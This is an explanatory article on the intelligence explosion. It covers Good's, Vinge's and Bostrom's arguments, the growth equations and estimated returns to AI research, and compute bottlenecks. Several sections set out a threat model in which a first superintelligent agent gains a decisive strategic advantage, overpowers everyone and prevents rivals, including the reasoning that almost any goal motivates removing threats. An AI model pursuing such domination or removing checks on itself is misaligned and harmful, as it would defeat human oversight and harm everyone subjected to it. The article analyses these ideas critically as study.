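# Rapid intelligence explosion and the argument that one superintelligent agent could dominate a civilisation

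## The two claims and the steps that connect them

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. Two claims about it are usually made together. The claim about speed is that progress could accelerate this sharply once AI can do AI research. The claim about power is that the first agent to emerge from such a period, whether an AI or a human mind running as software, could overpower everyone else and would have reason to stop rivals from catching up. The claim about power relies on the claim about speed but does not follow from it, and people can easily argue for one and believe they have established both.

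Opinions on the claim about speed differ widely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad wrote that it should be uncontroversial that the idea is false, though he allowed that others may disagree. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) called preparing for an intelligence explosion an urgent priority for governments. Their group of twenty-two includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the companies that are trying to automate AI research. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but it also arises because the two papers describe different events.

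### Good's argument and the word "unquestionably"

The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before 2000.

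Good (1962) had already expressed the same confidence in a simpler version of the argument. He proposed starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard, working up to that of a baby and then of a baby Newton, teaching the resulting machine how it is built, and asking it for a larger and more economical design. He predicted that explosive development in science would "unquestionably" follow.

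Good's premises establish that the machine can design a better machine, but not how long that takes or how long the next design takes after that. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) spells out the iteration that Good left implicit, in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. This chain explodes only if the rounds get quicker or the gains get bigger.

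Suppose each machine is 10 percent better at design than its predecessor, and the first round takes a year.

- If each further improvement is 5 percent harder to find than the last, every round takes about 95 percent as long as the one before, and an endless succession of rounds would fit inside 22 years.
- If each improvement is 10 percent harder, every round takes exactly a year. Growth is steady and nothing explodes.
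- If each improvement is 20 percent harder, every round takes about 9 percent longer than the one before, and progress tails off.

In the slowing case every machine still designs a better one, as Good said. His "unquestionably" therefore assumes that the difficulty of designing a better machine rises more slowly than the ability of the designers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence and answer that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop. Thorstad's case against the hypothesis rests largely on the same point. Whether Good's assumption holds depends on how fast research problems get harder, which has to be measured and cannot be worked out from the meaning of "ultraintelligent".

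Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the most careful philosophical reconstruction of Good's argument and reaches the same conclusion with less certainty. He argues from AI at human level to AI beyond the most intelligent human, and from there to AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, active prevention, and the machines or people not wanting to continue. He thinks the later steps could take only years, but he commits himself only to their happening within decades.

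He concludes that superintelligence will exist. His conclusion doesn't cover how many superintelligences there will be, who will control them, or how far ahead of the others the first will be. Those questions are part of the claim about power, which came from other writers.

### From runaway progress to a single winner

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought Good's idea to a wide audience. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will include the creation of still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He complained that Good had recognised the runaway but not pursued its consequences. Vinge thought such a machine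 would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that anyone could prevent the runaway, because each advance brings such a large competitive advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first.

In a 1996 essay that he later marked obsolete, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, used simple arithmetic to illustrate how quickly AI could speed up. If computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves computers, the next doubling takes two years, the one after it takes one, and the following two take six months and three months. Chalmers, who quotes the passage, calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's argument, because the speed of thinking and its quality could each accelerate explosively without the other. Cunningham and colleagues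 credit Yudkowsky with popularising, and plausibly coining, the term "recursive self-improvement" in his work of 2001 and 2008. It refers to AI that helps make better AI.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom linked the speed of an intelligence explosion to the power one agent could gain from it. As Thorstad summarises it, Bostrom calls a takeoff of machine intelligence "fast" if it lasts minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and argues that a fast or moderate takeoff is highly likely. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. A rival a few weeks behind on that curve would end up far less intelligent than the leader.

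Several terms from this literature need fixing before the argument can be put together.

A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Even a very strong chess program is not a superintelligence, because it excels in only one domain.

An *upload*, or whole brain emulation, is a software emulation of a particular human brain. It could run faster than the original brain, and speed alone might be a large advantage. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, and had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually talk his way out. He called a mind that is faster in this way "weakly" superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in quality as well as speed. Vinge's example of the difference was a dog's mind run at very high speed, which might never reach a human insight.

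A *decisive strategic advantage* is enough superiority to dominate the world completely, if its holder chose to use it. Pablo notes in *Decisive strategic advantage*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, that this superiority is relative to the opposition, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today.

A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Bostrom introduced the term before his book. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) says that this power can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so might a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten, or a "transcending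 upload", which is an uploaded person whose mind has been enhanced to superintelligence. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A great variety of independent agents can live within a singleton, and a machine singleton could be almost undetectable in daily life if it enforced only a few background rules.

A decisive strategic advantage is something an agent has, while a singleton is a state of the world, though people often confuse the two. An agent could hold the advantage without using it, leaving the world with many powers. A singleton could also form without conquest.

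### The argument in five steps

With the terms in place, the whole argument runs as follows.

1. AI automates AI research. AI systems come to do most or all of the work that human researchers do in making better AI.
2. The loop accelerates progress. Better systems make research faster, faster research makes better systems, and years of progress take months.
3. The leader's margin grows. Whoever enters this period first pulls further ahead of the others in capability.
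4. The margin suffices to overpower everyone else. The capability turns into a decisive strategic advantage.
5. The leader chooses to use it, and prevents rivals from arising.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Automation might be incomplete, with a few tasks that still need people holding up the rest of the research. Automation might be complete and progress might still not accelerate, for the reason Good's adverb obscures. Or progress might accelerate in only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets ever better at optimising algorithms while progress in the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy does not accelerate. It is not obvious that an AI with such narrow skills could rule anyone.

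The argument also assumes that the leader's margin grows. Ord sees reason to expect this, because a faster loop widens the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But the rival may also be improving through such a loop, or may copy the leader's results. Chan and colleagues list such diffusion among the things that could preserve checks on power.

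The next step is from capability to domination. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest, and that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They also concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. Finally, an agent that could take over might not want to. The usual reply is that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to remove threats to that goal, but this is a claim about motives, and facts about growth rates cannot establish it.

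Each uncertain step lowers the probability of the whole chain. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 33 percent. The probability that the world ends up under one power could be higher, because that could also happen in other ways.

The idea of a single winner without a fast explosion is coherent, as Bostrom's note shows. His "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it more likely true than not. As historical evidence, he cites the long progression from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and multinational organisations. A war fought with weapons of mass destruction could hasten the outcome by leading everyone to believe that the world needs a common authority. So could a moral code that favours those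 who follow it, once enough people follow it that the holdouts do better by joining. He also lists a technological breakthrough by a single agency, which could use its superiority to keep others from catching up, but this is only one of several routes.

A fast intelligence explosion is possible without a single winner. For example, four companies in two countries might automate their research within the same few months, hire away each other's staff and study each other's products. AI progress could then accelerate sharply in all four, leaving each with superintelligent systems but none able to subdue the others. So we can't infer from evidence that progress will be explosive that one agent will rule, or from a good argument against world domination that progress will be slow.

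### What counts as an explosion

Writers also use the term "intelligence explosion" for different things. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

People can agree on every measurement of AI progress and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion happened, because they define the term differently. Suppose the pace of progress rises tenfold for a year, then drops back as the research runs into some limit. This would quite possibly be the most important event in the history of technology. It would count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition but not under Cunningham and colleagues', since nothing went to infinity.

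Hardly anyone expects an explosion in the literal, infinite sense. Ord, who works on the mathematics of curves that become vertical at some date (finite-time singularities), is not sure that anybody in the field does. When a model produces such a curve, the sensible conclusion is that the model fails before that date. But the curve may still fit well for a while, over a large range of capability, so ruling out an infinite explosion should not reassure anyone who worries about the other kind.

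Cunningham and colleagues base their own analysis on *self-sustaining acceleration* rather than on the infinite sense. They mean progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Chan and colleagues treat this as necessary for an explosion in their sense, at least for one driven by software alone. It would not be sufficient, because progress might speed up only slightly each year and soon stop accelerating, without anyone outside the field noticing.

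Thorstad attacks yet another hypothesis, which requires accelerating growth that lasts until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calculates that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. A reader could accept his whole case and still expect a few years of AI progress to happen in a few months, which is the possibility that Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare for.

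The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has shifted in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues report a recent definition from Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, under which the term applies only when a technology has fully automated its own improvement. Ord uses it for everything from AI that helps a little with research to AI that does all of it, including cases where the gains quickly taper off.

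From here on, "intelligence explosion" has the sense Chan and colleagues give it, even where a source defines the term differently, and "recursive self-improvement" has Ord's wide sense, which doesn't imply acceleration. A *software-driven* intelligence explosion is one that better algorithms, data and code produce alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. It gets the most attention because a company can put improved software to work almost at once, while new chips require factories that take years to build. Chan and colleagues' definition is vague about how many years of progress have to fit into how many months, and how to measure that progress. They admit that a precise test for an explosion is tricky to write down, and they leave it to future work.

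## How AI research could accelerate itself

With a fixed stock of chips, AI research can speed up only if better software gets more research out of them. The software can become more efficient, so that it needs less computing for the same work, or more capable, so that each copy is a better researcher. If a company uses AI systems as researchers, halving the computing each copy needs lets it run twice as many on the same chips. Companies can often turn efficiency into capability, because a method that trains a system of a given ability with less computing can also train a more capable system with the original amount.

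The bigger or better workforce then finds the next improvement sooner, the company applies it on the same chips, and the loop repeats. Efficiency has been improving quickly even without much help from automated researchers. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, though cheaper hardware explains part of the fall. Engineers have long used a similar loop, designing better computer chips with the help of computers, but a fully automated AI researcher would do all of a human researcher's work, while chip-design software does only some of an engineer's.

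In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the loop as a formula in which the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the optimisation power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. These are the right quantities to compare, but the formula can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies how each changes as the system gets better.

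Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy example to show when automated research would speed itself up. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If those doublings instead take three papers and four and a half, they last a month and a half and then just over a month, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the loop accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers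 as the last.

### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for this contest, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Chan and colleagues use it in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, the amount of AI work that a fixed amount of computing yields. dA/dt is how fast A rises, and E is the amount of research labour at that moment.

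The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. But researchers duplicate each other's efforts, and some problems can't be split up, so λ is probably below 1. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 41 percent.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder. If it is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve, because they have already made the easy improvements.

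Under full automation the researchers are software, so E rises with A. Chan and colleagues assume that it rises in exact proportion. That assumption is safe if software quality means the efficiency of *running* AI, since halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of copies that can run. It is less safe if quality means the efficiency of *training* AI, because more efficient training produces abler researchers rather than more of them. E then depends on how many ordinary researchers an abler one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume proportionality here too, and acknowledge that this is potentially questionable.

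Putting a multiple of A in place of E, and dividing both sides by A, gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software quality rises. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Most writers express the condition for accelerating growth as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the *returns to research effort*. r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy example, r is about 0.63 when each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 when it takes one and a half times as many.

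The equation leaves out training data and the computing power used for experiments, and a shortage of either could hold back the loop even if r is above 1.

### An accelerating case and a fizzling one

Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of historical estimates from three subfields of AI research. They assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, because a recent estimate suggests that better software doubles training efficiency about that often. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling makes growth 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. After about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

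If λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0 instead, then r = 0.7 and each doubling takes about 23 percent longer than the one before.

| Doubling of software quality | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 10.3 months |
| Seventh | 0.9 months | 15.7 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 23.8 months |
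| All nine together | about 17 months | about 107 months |

The first year would give surprisingly little warning. After twelve months, software quality has risen about 13-fold in the accelerating case and about fivefold in the fizzling one. With steady doublings every 4.5 months it would have risen about sixfold. Most of the gap opens in the next five months, at the end of which the accelerating case has reached more than 350-fold and the fizzling one about eightfold. (Continued forever, the accelerating curve would become vertical at about 19 months.)

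People mostly argue about r, which determines only whether growth accelerates. How quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If both exponents in Chan and colleagues' example were halved, r would still be about 1.39, but reaching the tenfold pace would take about 32 months instead of 17.

The 17-month figure is hard to trust because it depends on the separate values of λ and β, which nobody knows precisely. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that when research effort and software quality both grow at steady percentage rates, the data reveal only the ratio of λ to β. The value of 1.40 for λ is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort should make it less than twice as fast. Someone could therefore accept that r is probably above 1 without trusting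 the 17-month estimate.

A fizzle can also be fast at first. Forethought considers a loop with the same r of 0.7 but an initial doubling time of one month, assuming that automation has already made research much faster. It also ignores duplicated effort (λ = 1), so each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, rather than 23 percent. Software quality still rises about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this with how much the best AI systems now improve in a year from software, chips and spending combined. Progress would be much slower in the following years, but by then the systems, which could already do all AI research at the start, would be about 30 times better.

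### The size of the automated workforce

Chan and colleagues' first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the same as today, when human researchers still do much of the work. A company that finished automating its research would also gain many researchers at once, because running one copy of a trained AI system takes far less computing power than training it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that a company with enough computing power to train a frontier system could probably then use that computing power to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

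Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce by counting tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. They estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day with the computing power it has for running models. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one day of a researcher's work. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The number of tokens in a researcher-day could be about ten times higher or lower, so they give a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies currently employ.

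The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost about as much to run as today's systems, which could easily be false at first. Forethought points out that the earliest such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Running costs fall as software improves, so this would only delay the huge workforce. The estimate also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving none for its customers. Tokens are a crude measure of research, because a model can write half a million of them and still fail the task.

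But even 2 million researchers would be hundreds of times as many as any company has now, and it's unclear how much faster they would make progress. Chan and colleagues support their case by arguing that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That is reasonable for a tenfold change, but it's hard to have intuitions about a change of several thousandfold.

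The growth equation doesn't help much here because its results vary so widely with λ. If 20 million automated researchers replaced 5,000 people, a 4,000-fold increase, a λ of 1.40 would make progress about 110,000 times as fast. A year's progress would then take about five minutes, which is not believable. With a λ of 0.39, which Erdil and colleagues found for chess software, progress would be about 26 times as fast. Forethought's rough estimate is much lower than either, with the doubling time falling from about six months to one or two months.

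Chan and colleagues concede that the equation may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour. The evidence for it comes from economies and technologies that grew by a few percent a year, and some research problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers are available. Yet the timing depends heavily on the size of the first jump. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, the same exponents would produce the tenfold pace in under four months.

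### Estimates from past research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. In the best-known work of this kind, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that fields as different as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more research to maintain the same rate of progress.

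For the US economy, their central estimate implies that r is about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues get a similar figure, 0.27, by dividing productivity growth from 1948 to 2014 (1.41 percent a year) by growth in research effort over the same period (5.15 percent a year). If AI research had returns this poor, the loop would stall almost immediately, because with λ at 1 and r at 0.32, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last.

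Erdil and colleagues also show how weak this evidence is. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Using the same data, they couldn't reject, at the usual significance levels, the hypothesis that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. The figure of 0.32 therefore depends heavily on prior beliefs, though this doesn't show that ideas have stayed easy to find. The data also measure the productivity of an economy, which is very different from AI software.

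Erdil and colleagues therefore looked at software directly, in five fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 | Computing needed for a given playing strength |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Computing needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Amount of practice needed to learn a task |
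| Logic (SAT) solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Efficiency in solving logic problems |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Efficiency in solving optimisation problems |

By far the best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test each proposed change by having versions of the program play each other, and they publish both the number of tests and the resulting gains in playing strength. This gave Erdil and colleagues 255 measurements of progress between 2013 and 2024, as well as daily figures for effort. (The chess range in the table follows from their standard error of 0.15.)

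The chess result is only slightly below 1, much closer than the result for the whole US economy. If AI research had the same exponents as Stockfish, each doubling would take about 6 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, ten doublings would take about five years, compared with just under four years at a steady pace.

For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues measured progress with a single average growth rate over several years. Some of these rates are rough. For logic solvers, which have the highest r in the table, they took another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and combined it with the familiar two-year doubling of hardware efficiency. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field.

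One observation can't determine r, so they used a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting range ran from about 0.03 to 37.5. For computer vision, the single observation narrowed it to between 0.82 and 2.42. Nearly all of that narrowing comes from assuming that the equation is right, and a single observation can't test that assumption.

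These four estimates call for caution for another reason. In computer vision, dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort gives 1.45, almost exactly the central estimate. The two figures agree partly because Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions that made steady growth in both efficiency and effort the typical case. For Stockfish, where they could check the simple division, it gives about 2.4, nearly three times their careful estimate. If the computer vision figure were too high by the same factor, its r would be about 0.5.

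These results leave a choice between good data about chess and poor data about AI. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil and colleagues worked, puts the most weight on chess in its summary, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, and calls it weak evidence against an explosion. It still considers it very plausible that returns to software research are above 1. Forethought gives the most weight to computer vision, because it is closest to frontier AI. Both choices have some merit, but besides being about chess, the chess estimate measures research effort by the number of experiments run, whereas an AI workforce on a fixed number of chips would add researchers.

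Chan and colleagues rely on a newer analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), which covers three subfields of AI research. Its central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields r could quite easily be below 1. The analysis adds only limited independent support for the earlier numbers, because Ho is also an author of the 2024 survey and both measure effort from publication records, with the survey counting authors and the newer analysis counting papers. Taken at face value, the estimates favour acceleration, but they are far from strong enough to establish it.

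### Which way the estimates could be wrong

Measuring research effort by counting authors or papers can make r too high or too low, because r depends on how fast the count grows rather than how large it is. In a young field, the number of specialists grows quickly because it starts near zero, while the number of people in neighbouring fields, whose ideas the specialists borrow, grows more slowly. Leaving out the neighbours therefore makes effort seem to grow faster than it did, which makes r too low. Including many people who contributed nothing could make r too high, if their numbers grew more slowly than those of the researchers who mattered. The prospect of progress may also cause effort to grow, because a field that seems about to advance attracts researchers. Erdil and colleagues raise this problem for their chess estimate but couldn't find a good way to correct for it.

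Existing estimates of r for AI research use the efficiency of training AI, but the number of automated researchers depends directly on the efficiency of running it, and nobody knows whether the two have similar returns. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning or better tools. Including these would probably raise r. Accounting properly for capability might raise it too, because it may be that no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one. If so, a more capable AI system adds more to the research effort than the proportional rule in the equation allows.

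Forethought tries to allow for these omissions by adjusting r upwards. It suggests that improvements which multiply the gains from better training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that gains in capability could plausibly raise it by up to another factor of two. Both factors are judgements rather than measurements, and they lead to a best guess for r of about 1 to 4. Forethought also cites higher values for hardware research, about 7 historically and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though it thinks these may be too high. But the hardware figures compare progress with total research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. A loop on fixed chips adds only labour, and Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when labour is the only input that grows.

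The most important bias probably works in the opposite direction, making estimates of r too high. Over the years these estimates cover, researchers had more and more computing to work with. If the extra computing produced some of the software progress, estimates that attribute all of it to researchers overstate r. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains when a developer trains with a lot of computing and relatively small ones otherwise. Researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale of computing, and if the supply of chips were fixed, there would be no new scales to move on to.

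Epoch AI thinks this dependence on hardware could block a software-driven explosion, and doesn't regard its own estimates as strong evidence that one is possible. Forethought lowers its best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between about 0.5 and 2 when the supply of chips is held fixed, which leaves both acceleration and fizzling well within the range. The size of the correction depends on how well additional researchers can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from the records of four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

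## What could slow or stop the loop

Even if r is well above 1, the loop could stall because there is too little computing power to test ideas or too little data to train on. Some of the work may also need people for years after AI can do the rest.

### More researchers, same chips

A company that automated its research would have vastly more researchers but the same number of chips for their experiments. How much the extra researchers could achieve depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between researchers and computing, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is above 1 they are substitutes, so a team short of computing can largely make up for it by choosing its experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer of the two limits how much the other can contribute. At zero they are strict complements, like buses and drivers.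 A company with one bus gains nothing from hiring 99 more drivers.

Suppose researchers and computing count equally at the start, and the number of researchers then rises 100-fold while the chips stay the same. The formula that Whitfill and Wu use gives these results:

| σ | Rise in research effort from 100 times the researchers | Rise with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | about 35-fold | no limit |
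| 1 | 10-fold | no limit |
| 0.8 | about 5-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.5 | just under 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0 (strict complements) | none | none |

If researchers and computing are substitutes, the loop accelerates when r > 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, the threshold is higher, and r must exceed 2 when the two have equal weight. If they are complements, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. But then a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

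The threshold at σ = 1 only determines whether the acceleration can continue indefinitely. At σ = 0.8, research effort could still rise up to 16-fold before the shortage of computing stopped it, which might be enough to fit a few years of progress into a few months.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to changing prices, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose. Companies would do this if they could use computing in place of people.

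But researchers need experiments, and useful experiments may have to resemble the systems that the company is about to train. Those training runs grew so fast that an experiment of nearly the same size became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments of this size instead of raw computing, the same shift in spending supports the opposite conclusion. The companies were spending a growing share of their money on experiments while the price of each one rose faster than wages, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

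Both estimates come from the same companies and years, so the choice between them depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. If a company can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand times as many of them. In the model, a fixed ratio like this doesn't affect whether an explosion is possible. But if automated researchers kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, they would in effect get more and more experiments out of the same chips, and computing power would limit progress less. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier. They think only more data can settle the question.

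The existing data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for each company's research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research computing cost a third as much as its training computing in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments is constant, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in the same year in which experiments took about 90 percent of its R&D computing and final training runs took 10 percent.

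The more optimistic estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, the estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold. It's hard to put much weight on either estimate.

Companies could get much better evidence by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress, though Cunningham and colleagues say this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

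### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how far small experiments can stand in for large ones. The researchers tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained very small models, with at most 29 million adjustable parameters, and swapped out the main innovations of the period one at a time to measure how much computing each saved. Most saved less than half of the computing. Multiplying the separate savings gives a 21.7-fold gain, but testing the innovations together showed a gain of only 7.9-fold.

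Most of the missing progress seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. The larger one is the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the switch gave a 352-fold gain at the scale of 2023 training runs. The other change was a better rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training text, which they estimate gave another 3.7-fold gain.

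The study accounts for a 3,360-fold improvement in total, and these two changes contribute 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. The multipliers depend on a very long extrapolation from tiny models to frontier ones, so a small error in the measured trend would change them a lot. The study also covers only the period up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

If the finding is right, it supports the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. Researchers who tested the transformer only on tiny models would have seen a useful improvement but would have had little idea how important it was. Some designs might even do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large runs, and a company that relied on small tests would discard them.

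It also means that part of the measured progress in algorithms doesn't come from new inventions. As long as companies keep building bigger systems, an old idea like the transformer saves them more computing power every year. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger transformers with the same design. Their efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a standard transformer. This kind of progress would stop if the number of chips were fixed, which is one reason to think that estimates of r are too high.

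A company limited to today's chips could still make some of the gains that depend on scale. It already operates at a very large scale, so if its automated researchers found a design that works best there, it would get the whole benefit at once. It would miss out only on the automatic yearly growth in the value of its old designs and on new designs that need still larger runs.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress helped more at large scales, but they suggest this may be because researchers were looking for algorithms that work well there. The computing used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, so companies had little reason to perfect methods for small runs. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers might try to get more out of the chips they had, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent. This is plausible, but we can't tell from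 past data how much progress they would make, because AI companies have never had to stop scaling for long.

### Work that still needs people

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do all but five days of the work. If AI does its part 10 times as fast as people, the project takes 14.5 days, and research goes about 7 times as fast. If AI is 100 times as fast, the project takes just under 6 days, a 17-fold speed-up. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project still takes five days, a 20-fold speed-up. Better AI can't speed up the project further unless it takes over some of the remaining human work.

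A 20-fold speed-up would compress a year's progress into less than three weeks, so a small remainder of human work doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. But progress can't accelerate further until that remainder shrinks.

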